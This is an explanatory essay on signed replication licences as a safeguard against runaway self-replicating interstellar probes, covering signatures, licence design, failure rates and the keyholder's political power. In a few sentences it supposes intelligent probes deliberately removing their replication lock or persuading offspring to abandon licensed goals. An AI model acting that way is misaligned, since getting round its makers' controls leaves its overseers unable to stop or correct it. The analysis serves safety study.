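# Signed replication licences for self-replicating probes: origin control and value lock-in

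## What is a signed replication licence?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds, such as asteroids and comets, and sends them on to other stars. A signed replication licence is a safeguard against runaway replication, meaning copying that continues beyond what the makers intended and that they can no longer stop. Every probe carries a device that unlocks its copying machinery only when the probe has received a message with a valid digital signature. The signature comes from the origin, the civilization that launched the first probes. More exactly, it comes from the keyholder, the person, body or machine able to sign licences, which need not be the whole civilization. Because the keyholder can refuse to license any copy, the safeguard also gives it a veto over expansion into space.

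Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) sets out a design that uses existing or near-term technology, but the probe would copy only part of itself. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) adds that the Voyager craft have given engineers about 50 years of evidence on how long machines last in space, while the probes' voyages would take tens of thousands of years. Everything that follows applies only if someone overcomes such problems.

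### Machines that copy themselves

The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine with the right materials and a program to follow could in principle build any device, including a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever applied the result to interstellar exploration, which is one reason they prefer "self-replicating probe" to the more common "von Neumann probe". They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first proposal for such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of a self-reproducing spacecraft to J. D. Bernal in 1929. Arbib's proposal already included the question "What if they start to mutate?"

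Robert Freitas produced the first quantitative engineering design for a self-replicating probe in 1979–80. Each probe would carry a 443-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical processors, assembly robots and a computer holding the machine's full description. In a system with a planet like Jupiter, the seed would build more of itself, doubling about every 54 years, until it became a factory that could make whole probes weighing 107,000 tons each before fuelling. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) likewise describes a collection of machines, with robots that explore and gather material, a slow assembler, and a large factory that the assembler builds. A probe sent out without the assembler can still explore, but it cannot reproduce, and it eventually runs out of fuel. This suggests that the keyholder of a replication licence needs to control only the making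 of assemblers, not of every drill and antenna.

Self-replicating probes are attractive because their builders only have to build the first few, which then copy themselves using material from other solar systems. If each probe builds two copies per generation and keeps working itself, the population triples every generation. After 24 generations, one probe has become 3<sup>24</sup>, or about 282 billion, which is comparable to the number of stars in the Galaxy.

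### The dispute over runaway copying

The physicist Frank Tipler used this growth to argue that no other intelligent species exists in the Galaxy. He calculated that probes with rockets no better than those of his day could explore the Galaxy in about 300 million years (Tipler 1981, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper). Any earlier civilization's probes should therefore be here, and they are not.

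The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build self-replicating probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, summarizes their fear that a copying error might produce probes that ignore any limit on their reproduction or attack the world that made them. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports Sagan and Newman's estimate that one probe's descendants could convert the mass of the Galaxy into more probes within 2 million years. They assumed much faster copying than Tipler had, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out.

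Tipler had in fact dealt with the objection before they made it. His 1980 paper concedes that an imperfect copy might lack the program that keeps the machine under control, and it offers three remedies. Engineers could build the control program so thoroughly into the probe's whole program that a copy without it would fail altogether. The makers could have the probes found colonies of their own species, and the colonists could destroy any probe that went astray. Or the makers could simply not mind, since a machine as intelligent as a human being would be a person with a claim to freedom. (On that last view a replication licence looks rather sinister, as a rule about which persons may have children.)

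Later writers took up the built-in limit. Wiley, who thinks Tipler had the better argument in the exchange, suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice". A checksum is a short number calculated from a long file. If the file changes by accident, recalculating the number usually gives a different result, which reveals the error. This is a reasonable defence against radiation damage, but not against an engineer, or a clever enough machine, that alters the blueprint on purpose, because anyone who can change the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature protects against deliberate changes too, because it works like a checksum that everyone can test but only one party can produce.

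### How a digital signature works

The method depends on a matched pair of numbers, a secret signing key that makes signatures and a public verifying key that every probe carries.

To sign a message, the keyholder first runs it through a fingerprint function, which turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length, commonly 256 binary digits. Changing a single bit of the message changes about half of those digits. The keyholder then combines the fingerprint with the signing key to produce a second number, the signature, and sends it with the message. The receiver calculates the fingerprint of the received message, uses the verifying key to recover the signed fingerprint from the signature, and compares the two. If they differ, either someone has altered the message or the signature is a forgery.

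Small numbers make the mechanism visible. In RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, the keyholder picks two secret primes, say 61 and 53, and publishes their product, 3233, along with another number, 17. That pair is the verifying key. Knowing the primes, the keyholder can calculate the signing key, 2753, which undoes the effect of 17. Suppose the fingerprint of a licence is 2790. The keyholder raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 65. That is the signature. A probe raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233, and gets back 2790:

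2790<sup>2753</sup> mod 3233 = 65

65<sup>17</sup> mod 3233 = 2790

If someone changes "2 copies" to "3 copies" along the way, the altered licence has a different fingerprint, perhaps 1146, but the signature still leads back to 2790, so the check fails. Forging a signature for 1146 requires the number 2753, which anyone can work out on paper by splitting 3233 into its two primes. Real keys use primes so large that the splitting takes an impractical amount of work. A large quantum computer could do it, though, so a different method with the same two-key structure would be better for an actual fleet. Barlow estimates that exploring the Galaxy would take around 10 million years, and no one can be sure that mathematicians and machines would fail to break any given method in that time.

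Someone who captured and dismantled a probe would find only the verifying key, which cannot be used to sign anything. A licence can also pass through any number of relay stations without the origin having to trust them, because a relay can delay or lose the licence but cannot rewrite it.

The mathematics does not protect the machine that reads the message. A probe whose checking device is broken or missing can copy itself without a licence. A signature therefore still depends on Tipler's first remedy, because the check must be built so deeply into the copying process that a probe cannot lose the check and still copy itself.

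### An example licence

The licence below is an invented example. It permits probe 0417 to make two copies of itself. The probe has just arrived at Tau Ceti, a star about 12 light years from Earth.

| Field | Entry | What the checking device compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Licence number | 0093 | Its record of licences already used |
| Design | Fingerprint of the complete blueprint | The fingerprint it calculates from the blueprint in memory |
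| Parent | Probe 0417 | The identity number built into the device |
| Copies | 2 | A counter of copies made under this licence |
| Place | Tau Ceti | The probe's position, from its star camera |
| Expiry | Mission year 2500 | The probe's clock |
| Signature | A number calculated from all the fields above | The result of applying the verifying key |

The probe travels at one hundredth of the speed of light, the speed Barlow assumes, and arrives in mission year 1200. It transmits its identity number, a survey of the system and the fingerprint of the blueprint it proposes to copy. This report reaches the origin in 1212. The keyholder reads it, decides that two more probes are acceptable and signs a licence, which reaches the probe in 1224.

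The checking device tests the signature first, then the fields. If every field matches, it unlocks the assembler line for one build and adds one to its counter. After the second build it locks the line again. Each offspring leaves with its own checking device, the same verifying key and a new identity number, but no licence, so it has to go through the same exchange at the next star. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the launch of its offspring, so the 24-year exchange could run while the factory is being built, though the exchange takes longer farther from home.

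Suppose radiation flips one bit of the blueprint during the voyage. The calculated fingerprint no longer matches the one in the licence, so the assembler line stays locked. The probe can still explore and report. It may also be able to repair the blueprint. Freitas's design kept six redundant data stores, and comparing them would probably show which one had changed. Once the bit is restored, the check passes with the same licence.

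The licence number and the parent's identity guard against reuse. A signed message remains valid however many times it is copied, so without those two fields, every probe that intercepted a genuine licence could use it repeatedly.

The probe can check some fields only as reliably as its own instruments allow. The signature proves that the keyholder wrote "Tau Ceti", but the probe relies on its camera to tell whether it is there and on its clock to tell whether the licence has expired.

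### What the keyholder can choose to sign

The exchange at Tau Ceti was a licence on report, which the keyholder signs only after hearing from the place where the copies will be made. An advance licence is signed without news from the place of use, and is either sent to the probe or carried from the start. This removes the wait, but also the keyholder's chance to react to what the probe finds. Barlow wants probes to treat systems with complex life differently, and in his most cautious version, a probe that finds such life reports it and does nothing else until instructions arrive. A keyholder could write an equivalent condition into an advance licence ("valid only where there is no complex life"), but then the probe would judge whether the condition held.

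An origin can sign licences in advance for probes that do not exist yet. This requires only a rule for numbering them, such as calling the copies of probe 0417 0417.1, 0417.2 and so on. At two copies per licence, the 282 billion probes of the earlier calculation would need about 141 billion licences. If each licence took up 200 bytes and did not specify a place, all of them would take up about 28 terabytes, which would fit on a couple of present-day hard drives. An origin could therefore give up its entire veto on launch day by signing all the licences then.

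The "Design" field is optional. Without it, the licence fixes only the number of copies, and the probe may copy itself in whatever form it has reached, including accidental changes and deliberate improvements. If the field is included, the keyholder also decides what gets copied. A probe that had worked out a better drill could not pass it on through its offspring's blueprint until the keyholder signed the new fingerprint. Tipler thought that probes would never become obsolete, because their makers could radio them plans for the latest devices. Under a licence that fixes the design, every such plan for the probe itself needs a signature too. The blueprint also includes the software that determines what the offspring will try to do, so the "Design" field is the part of the licence that bears on values.

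A licence that sets only the "Copies" field has a loophole. A universal constructor can build anything, so a probe could build a machine that is not quite a copy of itself and has no checking device. The licence therefore has to define "copy" broadly enough to cover such machines, for instance as any machine able to build assemblers.

### Earlier safeguards

A search for published work on signed licences for self-replicating probes found none. The separate parts of the idea do have a history.

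In principle, a signed replication licence most closely resembles what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture. The replicating machines carry no blueprint. A transmitter sends them instructions, and if the transmission stops, so does the copying. Freitas and Merkle compare this with the living cell, where ribosomes build proteins from instructions carried by messenger molecules from the nucleus. In one experiment, blocking a single type of messenger cut production of its protein by 98%. The safety comes from keeping the instructions physically separate from the machines that need them. Freitas and Merkle also think a single, centralized source of control is probably preferable for safety, though centralized control is also what makes a licence politically awkward.

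Machines in a plain broadcast system follow any instructions that arrive in the right format, so a rival transmitter could take them over. Requiring a signature would prevent that. The drawback is that a licensed probe already carries its blueprint and needs only permission to replicate, whereas a broadcast machine doesn't know how to until it receives the instructions. Licensing is therefore a weaker control, but it requires much less bandwidth. Barlow doubts that a radio link between stars could carry enough data even for system updates, and suggests sending the data on small, fast probes instead. A licence would be only a few hundred bytes, which a radio link could easily carry.

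Encryption could restore some of the lost protection. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for molecular nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft in 1999–2000, recommend that any machine carrying its own description store it in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint. A signature proves who wrote a message but leaves it readable, so an origin could use both methods, storing the blueprint encrypted and sending the decryption key inside the signed licence. An unlicensed probe would then again lack something it needs to replicate, at least until its first licence arrived. After that, the protection would depend on the checking device erasing the key after each job. The Guidelines also call for termination dates, audit trails and limits on proliferation with traceability. The licence's expiry date, licence number, copy limit and parent field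 serve much the same purposes.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, instead proposes a limit that needs no distant authority. It is modelled on the telomere, the stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that shortens each time a cell divides, until the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine stores its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that tolerates radiation well, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Every replication begins by physically removing one cell from the parent's tail, and the offspring gets a tail of the same reduced length. Copying ends when the tail is gone. With two offspring per generation, a tail of 13 cells caps the population at 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million. For the whole Galaxy, Ellery gives 24 generations and 424 billion machines, but his own formula yields 282 billion. The larger figure seems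 to come from adding the totals for every generation, which counts surviving parents more than once.

Ellery says the weak point is the second offspring. A tail works reliably for one copy per generation, but two copies with identical tails require a second counter inside the first. If the second counter sticks, the parent can keep building without shortening the tail, which Ellery compares to cancer. In his final safeguard, a third pass through the loop would trigger a stored computer virus that would wreck the machine's neural networks.

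A signature makes the limit adjustable. The length of Ellery's tail is fixed at launch, whatever the probes later find, while a keyholder can sign more copies for a promising region and none for a doubtful one. But the probe still needs a counter to enforce the "Copies" field of a licence, so the licence has the same fault that worries Ellery. A counter alone is also far simpler than a store of advance licences. The full set described above would fill about 90 million cubic metres of core rope, the densest memory Ellery considers at 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, while his tail needs 24 cells. Origins that intend to sign everything in advance would do better to fit a counter instead.

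Ellery had earlier studied kill switches that cut machines off from centrally supplied materials, but he rules them out for interstellar probes. A licence also comes from a central source, but it can be sent by radio, so it might work at distances where shipments of parts would not.

Barlow's exploration scheme is the nearest precedent for asking the origin's permission. Every 100 years, the colonies closest to Earth, which are robotic, send home the question "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they mothball the project and send word outward from colony to colony to build no more probes. Engineers would say the scheme fails closed, meaning that copying stops when permission does not arrive. Freitas and Merkle cite the same principle from the rules of a televised robot-fighting contest, which require a robot's weapons to lose power within one second after the robot loses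 its radio signal. Barlow also suggests software limits on the number of probes and generations.

Barlow's permission is much coarser than a licence. A single approval covers every colony and every design for up to 1,000 years, and Barlow describes no way for a colony to check that the approval, or an order to stop, came from Earth. A forged approval could keep the whole enterprise running after its makers had died or changed their minds, and a forged stop order, relayed from colony to colony, could end it. Signatures would let colonies detect both forgeries. The more distant colonies would benefit most, because in Barlow's scheme they receive Earth's messages only through a chain of other colonies, and a signature would let each of them check the original message for itself.

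## What dangers does the licence reduce?

A replication licence might guard against an accident in which a fault removes the lock from one probe and its descendants copy themselves without limit. It might also guard against a deliberate launch by unauthorised people, or prevent a race in which rival groups copy their probes as fast as they can to avoid losing stars to faster groups. The protection is strongest against accidents, because in an accident nobody is trying to get round the lock.

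### Accidental runaway replication

A population that triples every generation reaches about 1.6 million probes after 13 generations and 282 billion after 24. Ellery's figure of 424 billion matches the total over all generations, (3<sup>25</sup> − 1) / 2.

The risk of an accident depends on how many times probes are copied, since the lock could be lost each time. Every probe except the first comes from one copying event, so 24 generations involve about 282 billion copying events. Wiley assumes roughly one probe per star and puts the number of probes needed to explore the Galaxy at about 100 billion, within an order of magnitude.

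Wiley does not turn this into a safety target, but the step is short. If each event has the same chance *p* of producing an unlicensed copy, then *N* events produce *Np* such copies on average. Holding that average to 0.01, which means about a 1% chance of any unlicensed copy at all, requires

p = 0.01 / 100,000,000,000 = 10<sup>−13</sup>

or one failure in 10 trillion copies. With 282 billion events, the allowance shrinks to about a third of that.

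The mathematics of the signature accounts for almost none of the failure allowance. A randomly damaged blueprint has about one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> of matching a 256-bit fingerprint. Mechanical failures are more likely, such as a jammed counter or a factory fault that produces checking devices that accept everything.

Direct testing could hardly establish such a small chance. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need 30 trillion flawless trials, 300 times as many as the copies the whole exploration requires. A probe factory could not run that many trials in a year, though a circuit running a million checks per second could.

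Designers would more likely combine several safeguards, because the chances of independent failures multiply. If three safeguards each fail once in about 21,500 copies, the chance that all three fail in the same copy is about 10<sup>−13</sup>. But this works only if every new probe starts with all three intact. Producing enough probes for the Galaxy would take at least 24 generations, and a fleet that hops 5 light years at a time would need 10,000 generations to cover 50,000 light years. (Ellery's tail of 24 cells would stop such a fleet about 120 light years from home.) If parents passed on failed safeguards over 10,000 generations, each safeguard would have failed in about 37% of the lines at the far edge, and all three in about 5%. Each parent therefore has to test its offspring's safeguards and repair or scrap any faulty probes before launch.

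Wiley argues that the risk is small by comparing it with cancer. A human body goes through about 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copies needed to explore the Galaxy. If copying a probe were only as reliable as cell division, he argues, the whole exploration would carry about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk. About two in five people get cancer, so the risk would be about 4 in a million, well below the 1% target.

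The comparison assumes a reliability that engineers would still have to achieve. Cells inherited defences that evolution had tested for hundreds of millions of years, while the first full-scale test of a probe's defences would be the expansion itself. On the other hand, Ellery mentions a theory of cancer on which cells multiply by default and the body has to restrain them, and he notes that a machine need not share this default. He also reports that 85–90% of human tumours contain active telomerase, the enzyme that lengthens telomeres again, so tumours usually get round the counter that should stop them. Selection should favour this, because a cell that escapes the limit leaves more descendants than one that doesn't, and the same would hold for probes.

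In the tripling model, an accidental escape is most likely in the last generation, when licensed probes already occupy most of the stars, because two-thirds of all copying happens then. If the chance of an escape is 10<sup>−13</sup> per copy, the chance of one during the first 13 generations, when nearly the whole Galaxy is still empty, is only about 1 in 6 million.

### Would an escaped line keep spreading?

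An unlicensed copy is dangerous only if it can keep copying itself. Citing Sagan and Newman, Ellery (2025) describes an extreme case in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, in which probes reach about 10<sup>47</sup> within 150 generations and then eat one another. The Galaxy's stars weigh roughly 10<sup>41</sup> kilograms, so that many probes could weigh at most about a milligram each. Ellery argues that biological extinctions prove self-replication can end, and that error-correcting codes and a limit on generations would prevent the mutations that make probes diverge.

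Wiley thinks the two sides of the old debate were picturing different machines. Sagan and Newman imagined a civilization slightly ahead of ours recklessly adding replication to an otherwise ordinary probe, while Tipler imagined a probe at least as intelligent as a person, which would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. Wiley proposes that if we cannot imagine the disaster happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, we should dismiss it for probes as well. This argument offers some reassurance about mutation but less about licences, because brilliant humans sometimes decide that their instructions are wrong, and a probe of that kind might deliberately remove its lock.

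Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, gives a different reason for doubt, which is that copying errors would build up over generations until the probes failed. He draws on living cells, where ribosomes build proteins, including those of new ribosomes. An inaccurate ribosome may therefore build a slightly worse one, which builds a worse one still. The error rate settles down if accuracy is above a critical level, but otherwise errors grow until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. The same problem applies to machine tools that make machine tools.

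Kowald illustrates it with a deliberately simple model. The working condition of a probe after *n* generations is *S*, and the time it takes to build the next probe is *T*:

S(n) = q<sup>n</sup>

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S<sub>d</sub>)

*q* is the share of function that survives each replication, and *S<sub>d</sub>* is the level of function at which building stops. He sets *q* at 0.95, *S<sub>d</sub>* at 0.1, and *k* at 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. Function falls to *S<sub>d</sub>* after about 45 generations, so the expansion never passes 225 light years.

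Kowald grants that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to escape this fate, as cells do, but argues that nobody would want to. Results from distant stars would arrive long after everyone who funded the mission had died, and a less accurate probe would be smaller and quicker to copy. This argument depends heavily on motives. An origin that wanted to settle the Galaxy, or whose members lived much longer than the few millennia he allows, would have good reason to build the more accurate probe.

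*Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) rejects the claim that probes must fail after some number of generations. After considering growth rates, propulsion and the motives of the launching civilization and the machines, Ashworth concludes that probes "may spread freely on a galactic scale", given favourable initial conditions. Ellery agrees that error catastrophe is avoidable. He proposes error-correcting codes, but these don't address Kowald's argument, in which the machinery decays even if the software never changes. Ellery's other suggestion, precise measurement and calibration in every generation, does address this decay.

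The reasons for calm therefore conflict. Poor accuracy would kill off an escaped line, but it would also kill off the licensed fleet. High accuracy would make an accidental escape rare, but any line that did escape could carry on indefinitely. Even Kowald's limit would leave about 380,000 stars within reach, assuming a sphere 225 light years in radius with the origin's home at its centre and one star per cube 5 light years on a side. A signed blueprint would not reveal the decay, because the fingerprint would match in every generation even as the factory built worse and worse checking devices.

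A more basic doubt is whether any line of probes could sustain itself. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) considers making parts from metal powder, which avoids melting the metal. The process still needs long, very hot furnaces with heat-resistant linings, which the probe would have to make from local rock before it had a furnace. An escaped probe faces the same obstacles as a licensed one, so random damage is much more likely to leave a probe unable to copy itself than unable to stop copying.

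### Launches that nobody authorised

Sabotage is different because a saboteur chooses which part to break and can keep trying. Wiley sets aside the deliberate release of a cancerous probe by a civilization, arguing that neither side of the old debate had it in mind. But the main advantage of a signature over a checksum is that it protects against deliberate tampering.

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that once a civilization has spread over many independent star systems, a catastrophe that destroys all of it becomes close to inevitable. He lists ten possible causes. His best guess is that self-replicating machines are certainly possible and have a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilization if someone sets them loose. He considers the most likely motive to be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

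The argument rests on repetition. If each of *n* systems has a chance *p* per year of starting a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>nt</sup>

which approaches 1 as *n* or *t* grows. Stone supplies no value for *p*, but invented figures show how the formula behaves. With 100 million systems and a chance of one in a trillion per system per year, the odds of disaster pass 50% after about 6,900 years and 99% after about 46,000. The result depends on *p* not shrinking quickly. If better defences halved it every 1,000 years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13%.

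A licence could reduce *n*, the number of parties able to start the catastrophe. If every assembler needs a signature from the origin, a distant settlement with a grievance would have to redesign the copying line without the lock, or build a new one from scratch, before its factory could make weapons that copy themselves. The protection this gives depends on the settlement's engineers, and it might be small over thousands of years. A licence would not reduce the danger from most of Stone's other causes, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light.

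Several people who replied to Stone thought he had overestimated the danger from replicators. Lukas Finnveden doubted that they would end a galactic civilization, since an advanced society could probably watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they built up enough weapons. He put the chance that attackers have the advantage in space below 50%, arguing that destroying something very distant means concentrating a lot of energy on a tiny target, which can dodge by moving unpredictably. Another commenter, Buck, expected people to find a way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors along with the travellers. Jelle Donders suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light might put some settlements beyond the reach of any disaster, but Dan_Keys pointed out that such speeds do not simply add together. If two probes leave home in opposite directions, each at 70% of the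 speed of light, either probe would measure the other receding at about 94% of the speed of light, so a signal from one can still catch the other.

Stone replied that each threat on his list could probably be disregarded on its own, but that the whole list convinced him at least one or two were real. He also explained that "probably" in his title meant just over 50%. That is much lower than the essay's "effectively 100%", which assumes that such threats exist.

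If Finnveden's reply is correct, the Galaxy is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory is much easier than taking it. An escaped line could not then overrun occupied systems, and the case for licences as protection against extinction would be much weaker. Aviel Parrack, another commenter, argued that it would also be impossible to dislodge a settlement that practises slavery or torture, so preventing such a settlement from being founded matters more. Defence dominance also means that whoever reaches an empty system first can keep it.

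### A race for resources

That reward for arriving first drives the economist Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He treats space as a near-empty desert dotted with "oases" such as stars. Colonists send out seeds, and each seed that lands grows into a colony that sends out more. Because seeds on the frontier may travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, and it goes to whoever lands first.

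Suppose that the average colony at the front produces two successful new colonies. Some colonists there could launch sooner or aim farther, and accept a lower success rate. As long as they average slightly more than one success each, their numbers still grow, and they pull ahead to become the new front. Hanson concludes that the front stabilises only when its colonists are moving at the highest average speed they can sustain, with only one seed from each oasis surviving to found another colony.

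Some variety among colonists and enough time can produce this outcome, even if no colonist wants it. Suppose two groups travel 5 light years at a time at a hundredth of the speed of light, so that each flight lasts 500 years. One group spends 1,000 years building at each stop, the period Barlow allows. The other leaves after 900 years, perhaps because it skips the monuments. After a million years the faster group is about 240 light years ahead, and colonists who build no monuments are settling every new star at the frontier.

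*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later and plainer version of Hanson's argument, describes frontier colonists who spend almost nothing on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Hanson thinks they could still find nobility and happiness. He gives his package of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. That is a modest claim, but the stakes make it hard to ignore. Patient colonists who did not value the race could also copy the fastest strategy while the frontier lasted and build their monuments afterwards, if they still wanted monuments after so many generations and had not used up the material.

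Replication licences, which Hanson does not discuss, would act directly on the conditions he says the race requires. Colonists must have values that differ or can change, and enough autonomy to act on them. A licence that fixes the design stops a probe from passing on a hastier strategy through its blueprint, and one that names the place removes its choice of where to go next. A licence that does both would work like a title deed enforced by the probe's own lock. Hanson says that a strong, stable central government could also control the pace if it kept colonists' personalities nearly uniform, with each colonist suppressing deviation in its neighbours, descendants and future self.

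While the origin's economy is growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun colonists who break the rules. Hanson argues that this becomes increasingly hard once growth slows and technology levels off, and that a varied group that is far enough away and moving fast enough can ignore the centre entirely. A licensing rule would therefore have to be in every probe before the expansion began. The rule would also restrain only the origin's own fleet. Waiting for permission would be a handicap against an unrelated civilization that licensed nothing, so the origin would have a reason to relax the rule when competition was most intense.

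### What a licence cannot stop

A licence restricts only machines that still check for one. Withholding signatures does not slow a probe with a broken lock, a copying line that rebels have redesigned or a fleet built by strangers.

A single line of probes that escapes the licence can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose the keyholder stops the licensed fleet at 13 generations, or 1.6 million probes. One unlicensed probe that copies at the same rate will match that total in 13 generations, or about 19,500 years at 1,500 years each. Its line can then triple that total in the next generation, because the licensed fleet stopped before occupying most of the Galaxy.

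An escaped line of probes would be difficult to chase. Wiley makes this point about predators, in reply to Chyba and Hand's suggestion that mutant probes might hunt the others and so slow the expansion. Probes leave home in every direction at top speed, and a hunter has to stop and copy itself too. A hunter that stopped less often might gain on its prey in one direction, but not in all directions at once. Wiley meant this as reassurance that the exploration would succeed, but the argument also applies to any police the origin sends after an escaped line.

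The licence also gives no protection from the keyholder or from anyone who steals the signing key. If the keyholder signs billions of licences for a harmful design, every lock in the fleet will allow the disaster that follows. An engineer who defeats one lock frees one line of probes, but a thief with the key can license every probe within radio range. If the keyholder is to sign throughout Barlow's 10 million years of exploration, the chance of theft or misuse must stay below about one in a billion per year to keep the total within the same 1% allowed for accidents.

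## Does the power to sign copies amount to power over the future?

The case for saying that the keyholder controls the future fits into four lines:

1. Growth in space requires new copies of self-replicating probes.
2. Every copy requires a signature.
3. One body makes all the signatures.
4. So that body decides who grows.

The argument has no published source in this form. Its premises support only part of its conclusion, that the keyholder can stop any settlement from growing. They don't show that the keyholder can make an unwilling settlement grow. Whether the keyholder has even the power to stop growth depends on how sound the premises are.

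### Growing without a signature

The premise that growth requires copies is close enough to true. A settlement that may not build new assemblers can still get richer, because its existing factory can go on making drills, antennas and houses, but it does so slowly. Freitas's 443-ton seed, doubling every 54 years, would reach about 454,000 tons after 540 years. If the new machinery could not build more machinery, the seed would add only 443 tons per period, for a total of about 4,900 tons. The settlement without licences would then be about 1% of the size of a licensed neighbour, and it would keep falling further behind.

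William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a possible way round the signing requirement. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. A civilization with that much energy could reach each star directly, without probes copying themselves along the way. But the craft would still need to build an industrial base on arrival, a job MacAskill imagines general-purpose robots doing. Whether those robots would need a signature depends on how broadly the licence defines a copy.

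The premise that every copy requires a signature is much weaker, because the lock restrains only the machines that contain it. People, or machines as capable as people, could make a small workshop with hand tools and use it to make a bigger one. If they started with a workshop of about 443 kilograms, a thousandth the size of Freitas's seed, and it grew at the same rate as the seed, it would reach the seed's size after ten doublings, or 540 years. That is well within the 1,000 years Barlow allows for each stop. At a tenth of that rate it would take 5,400 years, still short compared with a 10-million-year expansion. Making the first workshop might be the hard part, given the doubts about furnaces that Centauri Dreams raises.

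The veto is therefore strongest over robots that cannot redesign themselves, and over young settlements that would die without licensed machines. An old settlement with good engineers could probably ignore it.

The premise that one body makes all the signatures holds only if the origin gives that body the whole key and nobody else launches a fleet. The origin could instead divide the key among several holders. If a rival launched a fleet, settlers would need new machines from it to benefit, because their existing ones would still check every licence against the original verifying key.

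### From veto to direction

A keyholder that can only accept or refuse what settlers propose has limited influence over where expansion goes. It gains much more influence by attaching conditions to its signature.

Suppose a settlement at Tau Ceti wants to launch probes to work on its own projects, while the keyholder wants some of each probe's working time for a survey of the Galaxy. Rather than have no launch, the settlement would give up as much as 60% of the time, and the keyholder would accept as little as 5%. If the settlement drafts the terms and the keyholder can only say yes or no, the settlement offers 5% and the keyholder accepts. If the keyholder drafts the terms, it demands 60% and gets it. The key is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from who drafts the terms. With a signed licence, that is normally the keyholder. Only a law or custom at home could restrict the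 keyholder to saying yes or no, because the checking device accepts any validly signed terms.

Whether such a condition is an offer or a threat depends on the recipient's alternatives. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, treats a reward that someone can refuse as an extra option that takes nothing away. An offer they cannot refuse reduces their freedom in the same way as a penalty. A settlement that can build its own assemblers can refuse the keyholder's terms and lose only some time. For a settlement that depends on licensed machines, the same terms are close to an order.

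The "Copies" field lets a keyholder favour one group without ever refusing another. Two lines of probes could each start with one probe and keep every parent working. If the keyholder licenses two copies per probe per generation for one line and one for the other, the first line triples each generation while the second doubles. The favoured line makes up 98% of the total after 10 generations, and the other line's share falls to 0.006% after 24. The disfavoured line might not know that the other has better terms.

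Each licence names a destination in its "Place" field, so the keyholder controls who gets which stars and can leave a star empty by never naming it in a licence. MacAskill discusses several other ways to allocate star systems, including finders keepers, an auction and a formal procedure. Finders keepers would favour whoever was powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was rich. He argues that if space is defence-dominant, the first allocation could last indefinitely, even allowing for later trade and gifts.

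Conditions on goals give the keyholder even more control. Through the "Design" field, it can refuse to license any blueprint whose goals it dislikes. A probe that shares the keyholder's goals needs few further instructions. This power is limited because the device checks the blueprint only when the probe makes a copy. Between copies, a probe could change its own behaviour without changing the stored blueprint. Its offspring would then start with the licensed goals, unless the parent persuaded them to abandon those goals.

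### Is an unused veto already a wrong?

A kind keyholder might sign every request without conditions. Political philosophers disagree about whether the power to refuse or set conditions harms anyone while it goes unused.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that it does. On his account, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Controlling the agenda can count as removing an option. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere at will. In Pettit's example, an employer who can dismiss workers for speaking out may let everyone speak freely at election time, but they still speak by the employer's permission. His 2024 chapter compares their position to a corridor in which every door is open but a doorkeeper could shut any of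 them.

On this view, a settlement is still dominated even if the keyholder has signed its every request for 10,000 years. A promise to keep signing would not change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes that writers in Pettit's tradition think only outside checks reduce domination, so self-restraint does not count. But if the keyholder signed every licence on launch day, and those licences left the design and the place open, it would have nothing left to withhold.

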